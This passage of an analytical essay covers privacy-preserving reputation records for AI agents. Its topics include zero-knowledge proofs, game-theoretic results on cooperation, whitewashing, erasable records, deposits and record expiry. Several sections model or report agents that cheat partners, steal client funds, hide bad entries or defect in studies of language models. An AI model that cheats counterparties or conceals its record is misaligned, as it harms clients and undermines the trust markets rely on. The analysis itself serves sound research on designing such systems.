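The machines differ, and the last two rows used graphics processors. The final row comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which compares published systems and also reports its own tests. Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than the system in that row, although part of the gain comes from a faster processor and Sable doesn't yet hide anything. At Song's speed, proving 20 model responses for one booking would still take two and a half hours.

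Proofs about records are fast enough to use, but agents have no standard way to exchange them. Gopalakrishna had to add a place for proofs to two common protocols, MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to each other, and ran the result on a local test cluster. ERC-8004's validation registry might have been another place to post proofs, but nobody had a working copy.

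### Ten questions

Even a perfect proof gives the hotel some information, because it shows that the statement is true. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) notes that a verifier shouldn't get closer to the secret by running the same protocol many times. That doesn't protect against a verifier who asks a different question each time, since each answer can reveal something new.

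Suppose a hotel knows that the program has between 0 and 1,023 bookings and wants the exact number. It asks for proof of at least 512, then 256, 128, 192, 224, 208, 200, 204, 202 and 201. The answers are no, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no and no, which leaves exactly 200. Ten answers are enough because each one halves the possibilities, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The program never sends a "no", but the hotel can infer one from a missing proof because the program can't prove a false statement. Song found a similar leak in proofs about models, where a failure to produce a proof can reveal something about the hidden computation.

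Dates are more sensitive than totals. By asking eight questions of the form "none upheld in the last *x* days", someone could find the exact day of the latest upheld dispute within a period of 256 days. If they also knew when the traveller was ill, they could guess the reason for the dispute. A hotel chain could spread the questions over several branches. Unlinkable proofs would stop it from combining the answers only if nothing else, such as the guest's name, connected them.

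One defence is to limit the questions hotels can ask. In Gopalakrishna's system, a governance team signs a fixed list of permitted tests, mainly so that a compromised agent can't invent an easy one for itself. The same list could stop hotels from inventing intrusive ones. If the only permitted thresholds were 50, 100, 200 and 400 bookings, a hotel could learn only which of five bands the program's total fell in, however many times it asked. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest that users could round their reputation down to a power of two, so 200 would become 128. Rounding also protects people with unusual totals, whom an exact number might identify.

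Coarse answers make the proof less useful to an honest hotel. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) recommended instead calculating scores from a random sample of feedback, so that nobody can tie a score to one person. But Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, warn that adding noise for privacy weakens the evidence, and they list the balance between privacy and verification as an unsolved problem. A sample could also easily miss the only entry that matters, such as one upheld dispute in 200 bookings, so a short list of coarse questions seems the better choice.

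### Refused on evidence nobody else can see

Suppose another hotel requires no upheld disputes in the past year. The program can't prove that, so the hotel refuses the booking. Nobody at the hotel can open the file, notice the hospital admission and make an exception. A borrower rejected by a lender can at least point to an entry in the credit bureau's file and demand an investigation.

The traveller can learn more about a refusal than the borrower could. SCHUFA could keep its weights secret, but the program can't prove that it meets a rule without access to that rule. The program also holds all the receipts, so it can show the user exactly which one caused the refusal.

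Getting that receipt changed is harder. Only the hotel that signed it can sign a correction, and there may be no bureau with a legal duty to investigate. Chishti and colleagues' design leaves room in each record for later disputes and reversals. If the hotel learned about the hospital, it could mark the cancellation as excused without giving the reason, and other hotels' rules could ignore excused cancellations. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as a good excuse. Gopalakrishna concedes that such judgements don't reduce to arithmetic, so a proof could show that the hotel accepted the excuse but not that it would have been fair to refuse it.

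For cases where the hotel refuses to change its position, the program could leave an encrypted copy of its receipts with an independent body and prove that the copy matches the tree. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* describes a similar arrangement for identity details, which an institution could supply after an incident. An appeals body could open the copy at a traveller's request. This brings back a record-keeper, but it would read only the contested files.

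Gopalakrishna leaves open whether a failed proof should lead to an automatic refusal or go to a person. For a hotel room, a cheaper option is to offer to take the booking if the guest pays in advance.

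## How much history cooperation needs

A public registry shows a hotel every rating an agent has received, while an anonymous credential may show it only a "yes". If a "yes" is enough for strangers to cooperate, most of what a registry publishes exposes people without helping cooperation. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys the game theory on this question. In a market with practically unlimited participants, either the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, or they look up their current partner in a central source such as a ratings system. Strangers can only look each other up, and how well that works depends on the kind of information they find.

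### The temptation to back out

Suppose two purchasing agents that will never meet again agree to share a bulk order. Each must order its half before knowing whether the other has. If both order, each saves $10. If only one orders, it loses $25 on the surplus, and the other gains $15 by buying some of that surplus cheaply. If neither orders, neither gains or loses anything.

Backing out always pays better. It earns $15 instead of $10 if the other agent orders, and it avoids a $25 loss if the other agent doesn't. But when both agents reason this way, they each give up $10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma and describe it with two numbers, *g* and *l*, after scaling the payoffs so that an honest deal is worth 1:

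| Agent's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −*l* |
| Agent defects | 1 + *g* | 0 |

The extra gain from cheating a cooperator is *g*, and the loss from cooperating with a cheat is *l*. For the bulk order, *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 2.5. A record can make cooperation worthwhile if later partners defect on an agent that defects today.

### Image scoring and standing

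Under image scoring, an agent's score rises when it cooperates and falls when it defects, and others cooperate only with agents whose scores are good. The score depends only on the agent's own acts, so it contains no information about anyone else. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) explains why this doesn't work reliably. Agents have to punish defectors by refusing to cooperate with them, but refusing lowers an agent's own score just as any other defection would. An agent therefore has no reason to treat partners with bad scores differently from partners with good ones.

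Standing solves this by taking into account whom the agent refused. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language models, describes one version. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" if it fails to cooperate with a good partner, but not if it refuses a bad one.

Nobody can judge a refusal without knowing the partner's label. That label depends on how the partner treated earlier partners, whose labels depend on how they treated theirs. If every agent has had 200 partners, going back two steps can involve 40,000 dealings. A central record-keeper could work out the labels and publish only "good" or "bad", but it would have to know who dealt with whom across the whole market.

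Standing also works less well when observers see different things. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues on the "leading eight", a family of rules for judging reputations that can sustain cooperation. But when information is private, noisy and incomplete, these rules can become unstable as observers' opinions diverge.

### A count and a threshold

Clark and colleagues found that a much simpler record can be enough. Each agent's record is just the number of times it has defected. When two agents meet, they see only each other's counts. They cooperate if both counts are below a threshold, *K*, and otherwise both defect.

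In the model, agents meet at random, and newcomers with a count of zero replace those that leave. An agent's count goes up whenever it defects, even if it was only protecting itself from a partner with a bad count. The system also occasionally records a cooperative act as a defection by mistake.

Cooperators are agents whose counts are below *K*, and *μ* is their share of the population. The rule lasts only if agents do better by following it than by breaking it, which limits *μ* in two ways.

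First, a newcomer must have no incentive to cheat a cooperator. While its count is good, an agent earns *μ* per round on average, because it earns 1 when it meets a cooperator and 0 when it meets a defector. Over its whole life it can expect an average of only *μ*², because its count will be bad for part of that time. The difference is *μ*(1 − *μ*) per round. Meetings with defectors add to its count at a rate of 1 − *μ* per round, so the first defection on its record can reduce its future earnings by at most *μ*. Cheating gains *g*, so *μ* must be greater than *g*.

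The other limit comes from agents one defection away from the threshold. Such an agent is supposed to defect when it meets a defector, which ruins its record. It could cooperate instead, lose *l* and keep its good count. It could then expect *μ* + *μ*² + *μ*³ + … = *μ*/(1 − *μ*) more honest deals before meeting another defector. Unless *l* is larger than that, the agent will let itself be cheated, and a bad record will no longer be much of a punishment. So *μ* can't exceed *l*/(1 + *l*).

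Both conditions can hold only if

*g* < *l*/(1 + *l*)

Clark and colleagues proved that when this is true, agents live long, and errors are rare, the right choice of *K* brings the share of cooperators arbitrarily close to *l*/(1 + *l*).

For the bulk order, the ceiling is 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. If 80% of agents were cooperators, an agent on its last chance could expect four more honest deals, worth $40, so it would accept a $25 loss to keep its record clean. Even at 71%, both agents cooperate in only about 51% of meetings, because both must have good counts.

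Now suppose the surplus is easy to resell, so an agent left alone with the order loses only $8. Then *l* is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. But more than 50% of agents must be cooperators to deter cheating, so no value of *K* works, and cooperation under this rule disappears in the limit. The smaller loss makes cooperation harder because agents near the threshold become too willing to tolerate defectors.

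The choice of *K* matters even when the condition is met. Suppose the system wrongly records 1% of an honest agent's deals as defections. After 1,000 deals, the agent has about ten defections on its record, so with a *K* of five, nearly every agent that lasts that long ends up with a bad count. Other agents then have to defect against it, which damages their records too. But with a *K* of 100, a newcomer could cheat dozens of partners before its count came near the threshold.

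In an example from Clark and colleagues, agents last five rounds on average and errors occur 2% of the time. If one recorded defection is enough to give an agent a bad record and everyone follows the rule, the share of cooperators settles at 25%. If it takes two, the share settles at 99% when everyone starts with a clean record, but at 65% when everyone starts with a bad one.

This is good for privacy because the partner only needs to know whether the count is below *K*, which an agent could show with a credential or a zero-knowledge proof. But the model assumes that agents can't edit or reset their counts.

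### Adding what the partner did

A first-order record depends only on its holder's past actions. A second-order record also includes how each partner acted towards the holder, but not the partners' own histories. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) compares the two. It classifies eBay's ratings as first-order and Airbnb's as second-order, because an Airbnb user can also look up what a partner wrote about others.

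First-order records, however detailed, can't sustain cooperation when *g* is at least as large as *l*. Suppose two agents swap translations that cost $5 each to produce and are worth $15 each to receive. An honest swap earns each agent $10. A cheat gains an extra $5 and its victim loses $5, so *g* and *l*, measured as fractions of that $10, are both 0.5. A defection carries the same penalty whether the partner was honest or a cheat, so any penalty large enough to stop an agent from cheating honest partners will also stop it from defecting on cheats. Agents then treat everyone alike, so a good record brings no benefit and they all defect.

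Many ordinary deals are like this, because doing a job properly often takes the same effort whether or not the other side keeps its promise. Recording the partner's action as well solves the problem, because the system can then penalise an agent for defecting on a cooperator and ignore cases where both sides defected. Clark and colleagues proved that these second-order records can bring cooperation close to 100% in any prisoner's dilemma if agents live long and errors are rare.

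| What the record contains | When it can sustain cooperation | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Count of own defections, with a threshold | *g* < *l*/(1 + *l*) | The holder, slightly |
| Own actions in order | *g* < *l*, and either *g* < 1 or *l* > *g* + *g*² | The holder, more fully |
| Own actions and each partner's action | Any prisoner's dilemma | The holder and, if identifiable, its partners |
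| Standing | A wide range of games | Partners and their partners |

Agents can cooperate in the $8 version of the bulk order, where the simple threshold failed, if they know the sequence of each other's past actions. For example, they can judge each other only on every tenth round, counting back from the current one, so a mistake affects only a tenth of an agent's later deals. But a dated sequence is easier to match with other data, as in the study that identified eBay purchases from the timing of feedback.

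A record can have some effect even if it is short-lived and few people see it. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) models agents that make two deals each. Some agents are honest by nature, and the rest cooperate only when it benefits them. An agent that cheats a cooperator in its first deal gets a mark that only its second partner sees.

When cheating earns 1.5 times as much as an honest deal, self-interested agents always cheat if a third or fewer of the agents are honest. If at least half are honest, all the self-interested agents cooperate in their first deal with a partner whose record is clear. They still cheat in their second, since nobody will see the consequences.

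Extra detail can even make a record a weaker deterrent. Padilla and Pagano (2000) argued in *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* that sharing only defaults can discipline borrowers better than sharing everything. If lenders can see that a borrower is otherwise excellent, one default barely changes their opinion. If they see only the default, the borrower looks like any other defaulter and so has more reason to avoid defaulting. Similarly, the travel program's user has less to fear from a no-show if hotels can see 200 bookings than if they see only the no-shows. But hotels that see only no-shows would be too suspicious of a reliable guest who had been unlucky once.

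### What language models do with a history

These results show that cooperating can be in an agent's interest, but not that agents will cooperate. Under any of these records, it is still an equilibrium for every agent to defect, because no agent gains by being the only one to cooperate. Researchers have therefore begun testing how language models behave when given different amounts of information.

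Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which *g* and *l* were both 1. They told each model to maximise its own points. Scores ran from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated. The models averaged 7% when they played once with no record. In the reputation tests, the models changed partners every round and had an 80% chance of playing another round after each one. Showing them the outcomes of their partner's last three rounds raised the average to 32%. Adding the histories of the partner's own partners, as standing requires, lowered it to 23%.

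That doesn't prove the extra history does harm. Nearly two thirds of the difference comes from one of the four games, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models did slightly better with the longer chain of histories, at 54% against 49%, when the researchers showed two past rounds instead of three. Still, the models made poor use of information that should have been enough in theory. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

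Free-form comments worked better in another experiment. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a game where one agent decides whether to help another at a loss to itself, and no pair meets twice. Without shared information, six of the models never helped, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. When whoever had received or been refused help could post a public message about it, in one of five tones from praise to criticism, agents helped 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

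Replacing the messages with a single 1 or 0 reduced cooperation sharply when nobody had told the agents which number was good. Telling them helped, but several models still did worse than with messages. So even a minimal record needs an agreed meaning, which many scores in the ERC-8004 registry lack. The messages may have helped because they contained a judgement, whereas Tewolde and colleagues left the models to interpret raw histories. Messages are also the hardest kind of record to keep private, and Zhu and colleagues warn about privacy and defamation.

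More history can also make models cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds, varying how many past rounds the models could see from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds, but 20.6% when it saw 80.

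When the researchers replaced the real history with invented cooperation of the same length, the models became much more cooperative again, so the length of the text was not the main cause of the decline. Apparently, an old defection had led to retaliation, which stayed visible and led to more retaliation. In ten of the 28 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however much history the models saw. Training one model on examples of forward-looking reasoning also largely prevented the decline, so the problem seems to lie in how some models reason about a long history. However, the agents kept the same partners throughout, so the experiment tests memory within a relationship rather than reputation among strangers.

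### How well the theory fits agent markets

Cooperation is in some ways easier in agent markets than in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent can usually decline a deal instead of agreeing and then cheating. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records are then enough to sustain cooperation, provided that an agent earns less by walking away than from an honest deal. Under that condition, nobody gains by refusing an honest partner, so the system can ignore refusals and penalise only cheating.

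A simple count also works when only one side is tempted to cheat. Both sides cooperate as long as that side's count is below the threshold. This is close to the hotel's situation, since the hotel mostly worries about whether the guest will turn up.

Speed could let an agent escape the consequences of a bad record in deals where both sides are tempted to cheat. The models assume that each side commits before it has fully seen what the other does. If an agent with a bad record can complete its half first, its partner has no reason to punish it, because under a first- or second-order record the partner's reputation depends only on what the two of them did. Clark and colleagues think most cooperation unfolds too gradually for this to happen, but software can often deliver its half of a deal instantly. Standing would avoid the problem because, when judging the partner, it also considers the first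 agent's record.

Every deal in the models also has the same stakes. In a real market, a bare count of past cheating would treat cheating on a $5,000 order the same as cheating on a small one. For large deals, payments that depend on each side's actions may work better than history. When Tewolde and colleagues let models agree on such payments, the models achieved 80% of the possible gain. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market with a similar option, where sellers can back a claim about quality with a warrant and pay a penalty if a buyer successfully challenges it.

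The biggest difference is that all the agents in Clark and colleagues' models are alike, so a record only has to deter them. A hotel also wants to tell reliable guests from unreliable ones, so it needs the number of comparable bookings as well as the number of no-shows. It still doesn't need to know where the bookings were.

None of these records would show that the hospital admission caused the cancellation, since even a second-order record covers only what the hotel did. But if the threshold allows for one or two cancellations, a traveller who has been unlucky once or twice never has to explain them. Anyone who travels often enough would eventually reach a fixed threshold, so it would have to rise with the number of bookings, or old cancellations would have to stop counting.

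## Whether an agent can escape a bad record

A limit on past defections deters cheating only if agents can't reset or edit their counts. An agent that has reached the limit could register under a new identity, or keep its identity and hide the worst entries in its record.

Whitewashing, or escaping a bad record by taking a new identity, depends more on how easy it is to get a new identity than on privacy, which people tend to blame. ERC-8004's registry is completely public, yet an operator can still abandon one identity there and create another. A credential that hides its holder's name can prevent this if the issuer gives each person only one.

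### The price of a free name

Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation survives when new names are free. In dollar terms, two honest partners in their game earn $10 each. An agent that cheats an honest partner gets $20, and the partner loses $10. If both cheat, both get nothing. After each round, some agents leave, newcomers replace them, and everyone meets a new partner at random. All past behaviour is public, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

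If agents had permanent names, they could refuse to cooperate with anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone would behave. This doesn't work when agents can change names freely, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Agents could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but then one person pressing the wrong key would end all cooperation in the market.

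A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent sometimes cheats it. If agents live a long time, the cheating needs to happen in about half of these meetings. A cheated newcomer loses $10 instead of earning $10, so the dues average about $10. An agent gains the same amount by cheating once, so it no longer profits from cheating and returning under a new name.

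The established agents pocket about half of the dues, so the market as a whole loses only about $5 per newcomer. If a share α of agents leaves each round, the market achieves

1 − α/(2 − α)

of the value of full cooperation. That is 94.7% if agents make ten deals on average and 99.5% if they make 100. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better. Starting newcomers on small deals, which sounds kinder, does worse in their model because it wastes value instead of passing it to someone else.

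The theorem assumes a market so large that somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. It also assumes that agents make more than about three deals on average, don't know which deal will be their last, and face no court or platform that punishes cheats. If a court or platform does punish cheats, or if the same partners keep meeting, newcomers may not need to suffer as much.

Honest newcomers who stay get about half of their dues back by collecting from later arrivals, but an agent created for a single errand leaves before it can collect anything. This matters for AI agents because many identities may last for only one session. If agents average four deals each, the market loses 14% of the value of cooperation.

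Newcomers may also have to give up some privacy. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies that a girl deceived for months. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information proving that they were such parents, and the suspicion discouraged some newcomers.

### Keeping the good and hiding the bad

An agent that whitewashes its record loses its good ratings, while one that hides only its bad ratings keeps the good ones, which is far more destructive to cooperation. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied agents that can erase any entry in their records. Partners see what is left but can't tell how many deals there were. Pei proved that if such agents live long enough, they almost never cooperate, whatever the equilibrium. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version as Pei (2026).

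The proof relies on the agent's ability to erase entries, which lets it show the same record tomorrow as today, whatever it does in between. Its prospects therefore never get worse, so nobody can punish it. Partners can only use rewards to keep it honest, and each honest deal must improve its prospects by at least as much as it gave up by not cheating. Since those prospects have a maximum, the rewards eventually run out.

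In the $10 game, suppose an agent values each deal 1% less than the one before and has a one in 1,000 chance of leaving after each. It could earn at most $20 a deal, by cheating an honest partner every time, so its whole future is worth at most about $1,820. The agent gives up at least $10 each time it deals honestly, so each honest deal must add slightly more than $10 to the value of its future, which can happen only about 180 times. The average agent makes 1,000 deals, and Pei's formula limits the honest share to 16.5%. If the average were 10,000 deals, the limit would be about 2%. Erasing therefore does more harm when agents stay longer, although free names do less.

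Software that makes a deal every few seconds has little reason to discount each one by 1%. With no discounting, the same formula would allow up to 86% of deals to be honest. But another of Pei's theorems holds however patient the agents are. If a record covers only the agent's own conduct, and an honest agent loses at least as much to a cheat as a cheat gains from an honest partner, no cooperation survives in any equilibrium that is robust to small private differences in what agents want.

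An agent with the best possible record has nothing left to earn, so it always cheats and erases the evidence. Its partners can work this out. They have no more reason to cooperate with an agent that is sure to cheat than with any other, so the best record brings no reward and nobody tries to earn it. The simple count and threshold work only in games that meet this condition, so the record that exposes the least fails when agents can erase evidence.

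### Why the missing total matters

All of this depends on partners not knowing how many deals are missing. A hotel that knows the travel program made 201 bookings can treat a missing receipt as a bad one, so the program gains nothing by hiding it. According to an earlier version of the paper, Pei (2024), the result no longer holds if the record shows the number of unreported deals or the exact date of each reported one. If an agent keeps hiding new deals, partners can then see the number of unreported deals rise or the latest reported date become old.

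The earlier version also shows that the problem remains when agents choose different entries to show each partner, or when the number they may show is limited. The problem therefore affects simple forms of selective disclosure, in which an agent shows some parts of its record and withholds others. A proof of "at least 200 good bookings" has the same flaw, since later misconduct can't make it false. So do schemes that count only positive votes. These schemes can help a hotel find agents that have behaved well, but they give a top-rated agent little reason to keep behaving well.

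Selective disclosure can still work if the agent proves that nothing is missing, and the total can stay private as long as the proof uses it. But occasional checks may not be enough. Pei found that long-lived agents still rarely cooperate even when they can erase entries most of the time rather than always.

These models assume every agent is selfish, but real markets contain some honest ones. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) considered a firm that is either honest by nature or an opportunist that can easily erase its history. Customers expect an honest firm to have a long record, so they distrust any firm with a short one. An opportunist has some incentive to build a good record, but if firms last long enough, building it takes so long that the firm gains almost nothing overall. Even a small share of opportunists is enough to cause this. Honest firms in such a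 market would benefit from a rule that revealed hidden entries, even if it exposed a few of their own failures.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Even an agent that can't hide anything may decide that its reputation is worth less than what it could steal. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that handles clients' money for a fee. In each period, the agent either serves its clients or takes some of their money and starts again with a damaged or new reputation.

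A good reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both the future fees it would lose by cheating and the amount it could steal. Suppose the agent keeps 6% of the money it handles and could steal 70%, as in the paper's main numerical example. An extra $100 of business per period then adds $70 to a one-time theft and $6 per period to the agent's fees. Those extra fees are worth $6/(1 − β), where β is the agent's discount factor, the value today of a dollar next period. If β is 0.9, they are worth $60, which is less than the extra $70 it could steal, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If β is 0.95, they are worth $120, so a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. This comparison assumes that reputations change slowly and that there is no deposit.

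Gatta and colleagues also find that an agent is generally more tempted to steal if it can then carry on under its old name with somewhat lower ratings than if it has to start from nothing. A proven cheat may therefore prefer keeping its name to whitewashing if the marketplace barely lowers its score.

A deposit can make up the difference when reputation isn't enough. Take an agent that earns $1,000 a month and would need six months to rebuild its business under a new name, earning nothing in the meantime. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the lost profits are worth

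$1,000 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁵) ≈ $5,850

If the agent can take $8,000 of its clients' money, its net gain from cheating is about $2,150. A deposit slightly larger than that gain, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, removes the incentive.

The required deposit depends on how quickly business returns. If profits climbed back steadily over the six months instead of all at once, the agent would lose only about $3,440 and the deposit would have to be about $4,560. The deposit also has to grow with the agent's success. If a better reputation doubled both the monthly profit and the possible theft, the original $2,150 would be only half the amount needed.

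Deposits also cost honest agents money. If money could earn 1% a month elsewhere, tying up $2,150 costs about $21 a month. Gatta and colleagues find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into their work, because each new client becomes less profitable. They recommend the smallest deposit that deters cheating and suggest paying interest on it.

### What each remedy needs to know

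The remedies for cheap names differ a great deal in how much anyone has to learn about an agent or its user:

| Remedy | What somebody must learn | Cost to honest agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Which deals belong to one pseudonym | Poor terms at first | Short-lived agents never finish it |
| Entry fee | That the agent paid | The fee | Rich cheats can afford it |
| One identity per person | Who the person is, when they enrol | Dependence on the issuer | A mistaken ban is hard to escape |
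| Deposit | What happened in a disputed deal | Money tied up | Somebody must judge the dispute |
| Escrow | Whether each job was done | Fees and delay | It covers only the price |
| Spending limit | Nothing about the past | Fewer large deals | Small thefts add up |

Entry fees are the simplest of these because nobody has to judge anyone's behaviour, but Friedman and Resnick show that they work badly when some people are much richer than others. Suppose each agent expects ten deals worth $10 each, and money matters a hundredth as much to rich operators as to poor ones. The fee would have to exceed $1,000 to stop a rich operator from cheating for a $10 gain, and no poor operator would pay that to earn $100. Sharing the fees among members would return the money to honest ones on average, but it would encourage people to stay just to collect their share.

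Binding an identity to a person is a much stronger deterrent. If the operator in the deposit example could never return, it would lose $1,000 a month forever. That loss is worth $100,000 at the same discount factor, so no deposit would be needed to deter an $8,000 theft. But an operator banned by mistake would lose the same $100,000, so this remedy requires a good appeals process.

A deposit could replace much of what the hotel wants from a record. Suppose the hotel thinks an unknown guest has an even chance of turning up. Holding the room would lose it $40 on average (0.5 × $60 minus 0.5 × $140). If the guest forfeits $80 by staying away, the hotel breaks even, and a $140 deposit would protect it completely. The hotel wouldn't need to know anything about the guest's other trips. However, a guest who went into hospital would lose the deposit unless they told somebody about the illness in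 order to be excused. The guest could at least choose to give up the deposit and keep the illness private, which a public record doesn't allow.

Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum escrow standard from February 2026 in which an evaluator decides whether to release the payment to the agent or refund the client. This stops an agent from taking the money and vanishing, but it doesn't help a client whose agent delivers the work and then leaks confidential files. The evaluator may also need to see those files to judge the work. Friedman and Resnick warn that escrow adds substantial transaction costs.

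Spending limits require the least information, and Loosemore recommends adding a way to undo the action. But a limit that protects each client may not deter the agent. If 80 clients each trust it with $100, it can still take $8,000. Deterrence requires a limit on the total, and somebody would have to add up what all the agent's clients entrust to it to enforce one.

For small purchases, a spending limit and a modest deposit seem better than a detailed history because they work for newcomers and reveal little. For larger jobs, where the possible harm far exceeds what an honest agent could afford to deposit, clients will probably still want an identity that its owner can't easily replace.

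### Selling the name or changing the model

An operator may be able to sell a good identity instead of abandoning it. On ERC-8004, the ratings stay with the identity token when its owner transfers the token. Gatta and colleagues point out that the registry provides only a "protocol identity", which doesn't establish who is economically responsible for the agent.

Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that the chance to sell a name privately gives its owner a reason to behave well right up to retirement. This could help with sellers who cheat customers just before they quit. But in the deposit example, a cheat could outbid every honest buyer for the name. An honest newcomer would pay up to $5,850 for the established identity, since it saves six months of rebuilding, while a cheat would pay up to $8,000.

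Requiring each new owner to post a $2,150 deposit would remove the cheat's advantage. A registry could also show the date of the last transfer, so counterparties could give less weight to earlier ratings. This would reveal that the owner had changed without identifying either owner. But an operator could avoid the notice by selling the whole company, or the secret key that controls the token, without transferring the token itself.

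The operator can also keep the name and replace the AI model behind it. Operators update their agents all the time and can do this without intending fraud, but they may have a reason to switch to a cheaper model once the ratings are high. In Gatta and colleagues' model, an honest agent's best level of effort falls as its rating rises, because further praise brings in less extra business. A longer track record raises that level of effort, because it makes each improvement in the rating more valuable.

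Wiping the record at every update would be too harsh. If rebuilding it takes six months and the operator updates the model every month, the agent would never finish, and the operator might delay updates that fix dangerous faults. A more sensible rule would keep the old ratings, label each with its model version, and give them less weight until the new version has its own. The label would reveal something about the operator's business but almost nothing about the user. Counterparties would still have to trust the operator to report the change, or pay for proof of which model ran.

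## How long a bad record should last

A new model is one reason to give old ratings less weight. Credit law goes further by forbidding bureaus to report failures after a set time. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) reports that 113 countries had credit bureaus in 2007 and that more than 90% of them had such a limit.

When the US Congress debated in 1969 and 1970 how long bad records should stay in credit reports, supporters of limits argued that people need a fresh start, old information is less reliable, and computers had little room to store it. Opponents replied that borrowers would try less hard to repay, lenders would tighten credit, and honest borrowers would subsidise dishonest ones. Storage is no longer a problem, but economists still disagree about the other arguments.

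### How a permanent record can end trade

*Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2024) shows that keeping every record can destroy a market. In its model, sellers' quality changes by chance over time, and buyers report on sellers to an intermediary that decides what later buyers see. If average quality is low and the intermediary never deletes anything, trade eventually stops. Trade can survive if the intermediary deletes records, but it must delete bad ones late and good ones early.

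A made-up example, much simpler than their market, shows how this can happen. Each month, an agent is either reliable, and all its guests turn up, or unreliable, and none do. A reliable agent has a 10% chance of becoming unreliable the next month, and an unreliable one has a 5% chance of becoming reliable, so in the long run a third of agents are reliable. As before, a hotel holds a room only if the guest has at least a 70% chance of turning up.

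An agent that was reliable last month has a 90% chance of being reliable now, so hotels accept it. Once it fails, its chance of being reliable recovers over time but never rises above a third. Hotels that can see the old failure will never accept the agent again, and without bookings it can't show that it has improved. Hotels also reject newcomers, because they have only a one in three chance of being reliable, so no one replaces the agents that fail. Each month a tenth of the working agents fail and drop out, which leaves 28% after a year and fewer than 1% after four years.

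This happens only because average quality is low. If unreliable agents had a 30% chance of improving each month, three quarters of all agents would be reliable in the long run. Hotels would then take a failed agent back after six months, even if they could still see the failure on its record.

Now suppose that bad marks expire and hotels see no good marks at all. An agent whose mark has just expired looks the same as one that has been reliable for a year, so hotels have to judge them as a group. The table shows what would happen if hotels accepted every agent without a mark:

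| Months a bad mark lasts | Share of unmarked agents that are reliable | Hotel's average profit per booking | Share of all agents that are unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | −$17 | 46% |
| 6 | 69% | −$1 | 35% |
| 12 | 75% | $9 | 25% |
| 24 | 77% | $13 | 15% |

If bad marks expire after six months or less, so many unreliable agents come back that hotels lose money and would stop accepting any agents. If marks last two years, each booking is safer, but few agents can get one. The hotels' combined profit is highest when marks last about 15 months.

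Showing good marks would undermine this arrangement, which is probably why good and bad marks need different treatment. If hotels could see which agents had been reliable last month, they would choose only those agents and earn $40 a booking on average. An agent returning after a failure would have no recent good marks, so it would never get a second chance, and the market would shrink as it did with permanent records.

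Deleting good records would take away most of the credit the travel program earned from its 200 bookings. It would also be hard to enforce if agents hold their own signed receipts. Reliable agents would show theirs to any hotel that asked, and hotels would suspect agents that had none of being unreliable.

### Hiding the date

Deleting bad records on schedule can fail if lenders see exactly how old each record is. *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017) studies a market where each borrower deals with each lender only once, so the only penalty for defaulting is being refused loans by later lenders.

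Suppose a default stays on file for five years. A borrower whose default is about to disappear has as much to lose from another default as someone with a clean file, so a lender can safely make the loan. But if lenders lend at that point, the real penalty is a little shorter than five years, and a borrower slightly further from the end is now in the same position, so lenders can profitably lend to that borrower too. Repeating the argument shortens the penalty to nothing. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, and nobody lends.

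Bhaskar and Thomas solve this by telling lenders only whether the borrower has defaulted within the period. Lenders then can't tell borrowers whose records are about to clear from recent defaulters, who have little to lose by defaulting again because they already face a long exclusion. The period may need to be longer than it takes to deter borrowers from defaulting, because those with a default on record must also be risky enough as a group that lenders refuse them.

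An agent could give this kind of answer with a zero-knowledge proof of "no upheld dispute in the past 12 months", as long as hotels couldn't vary the period.

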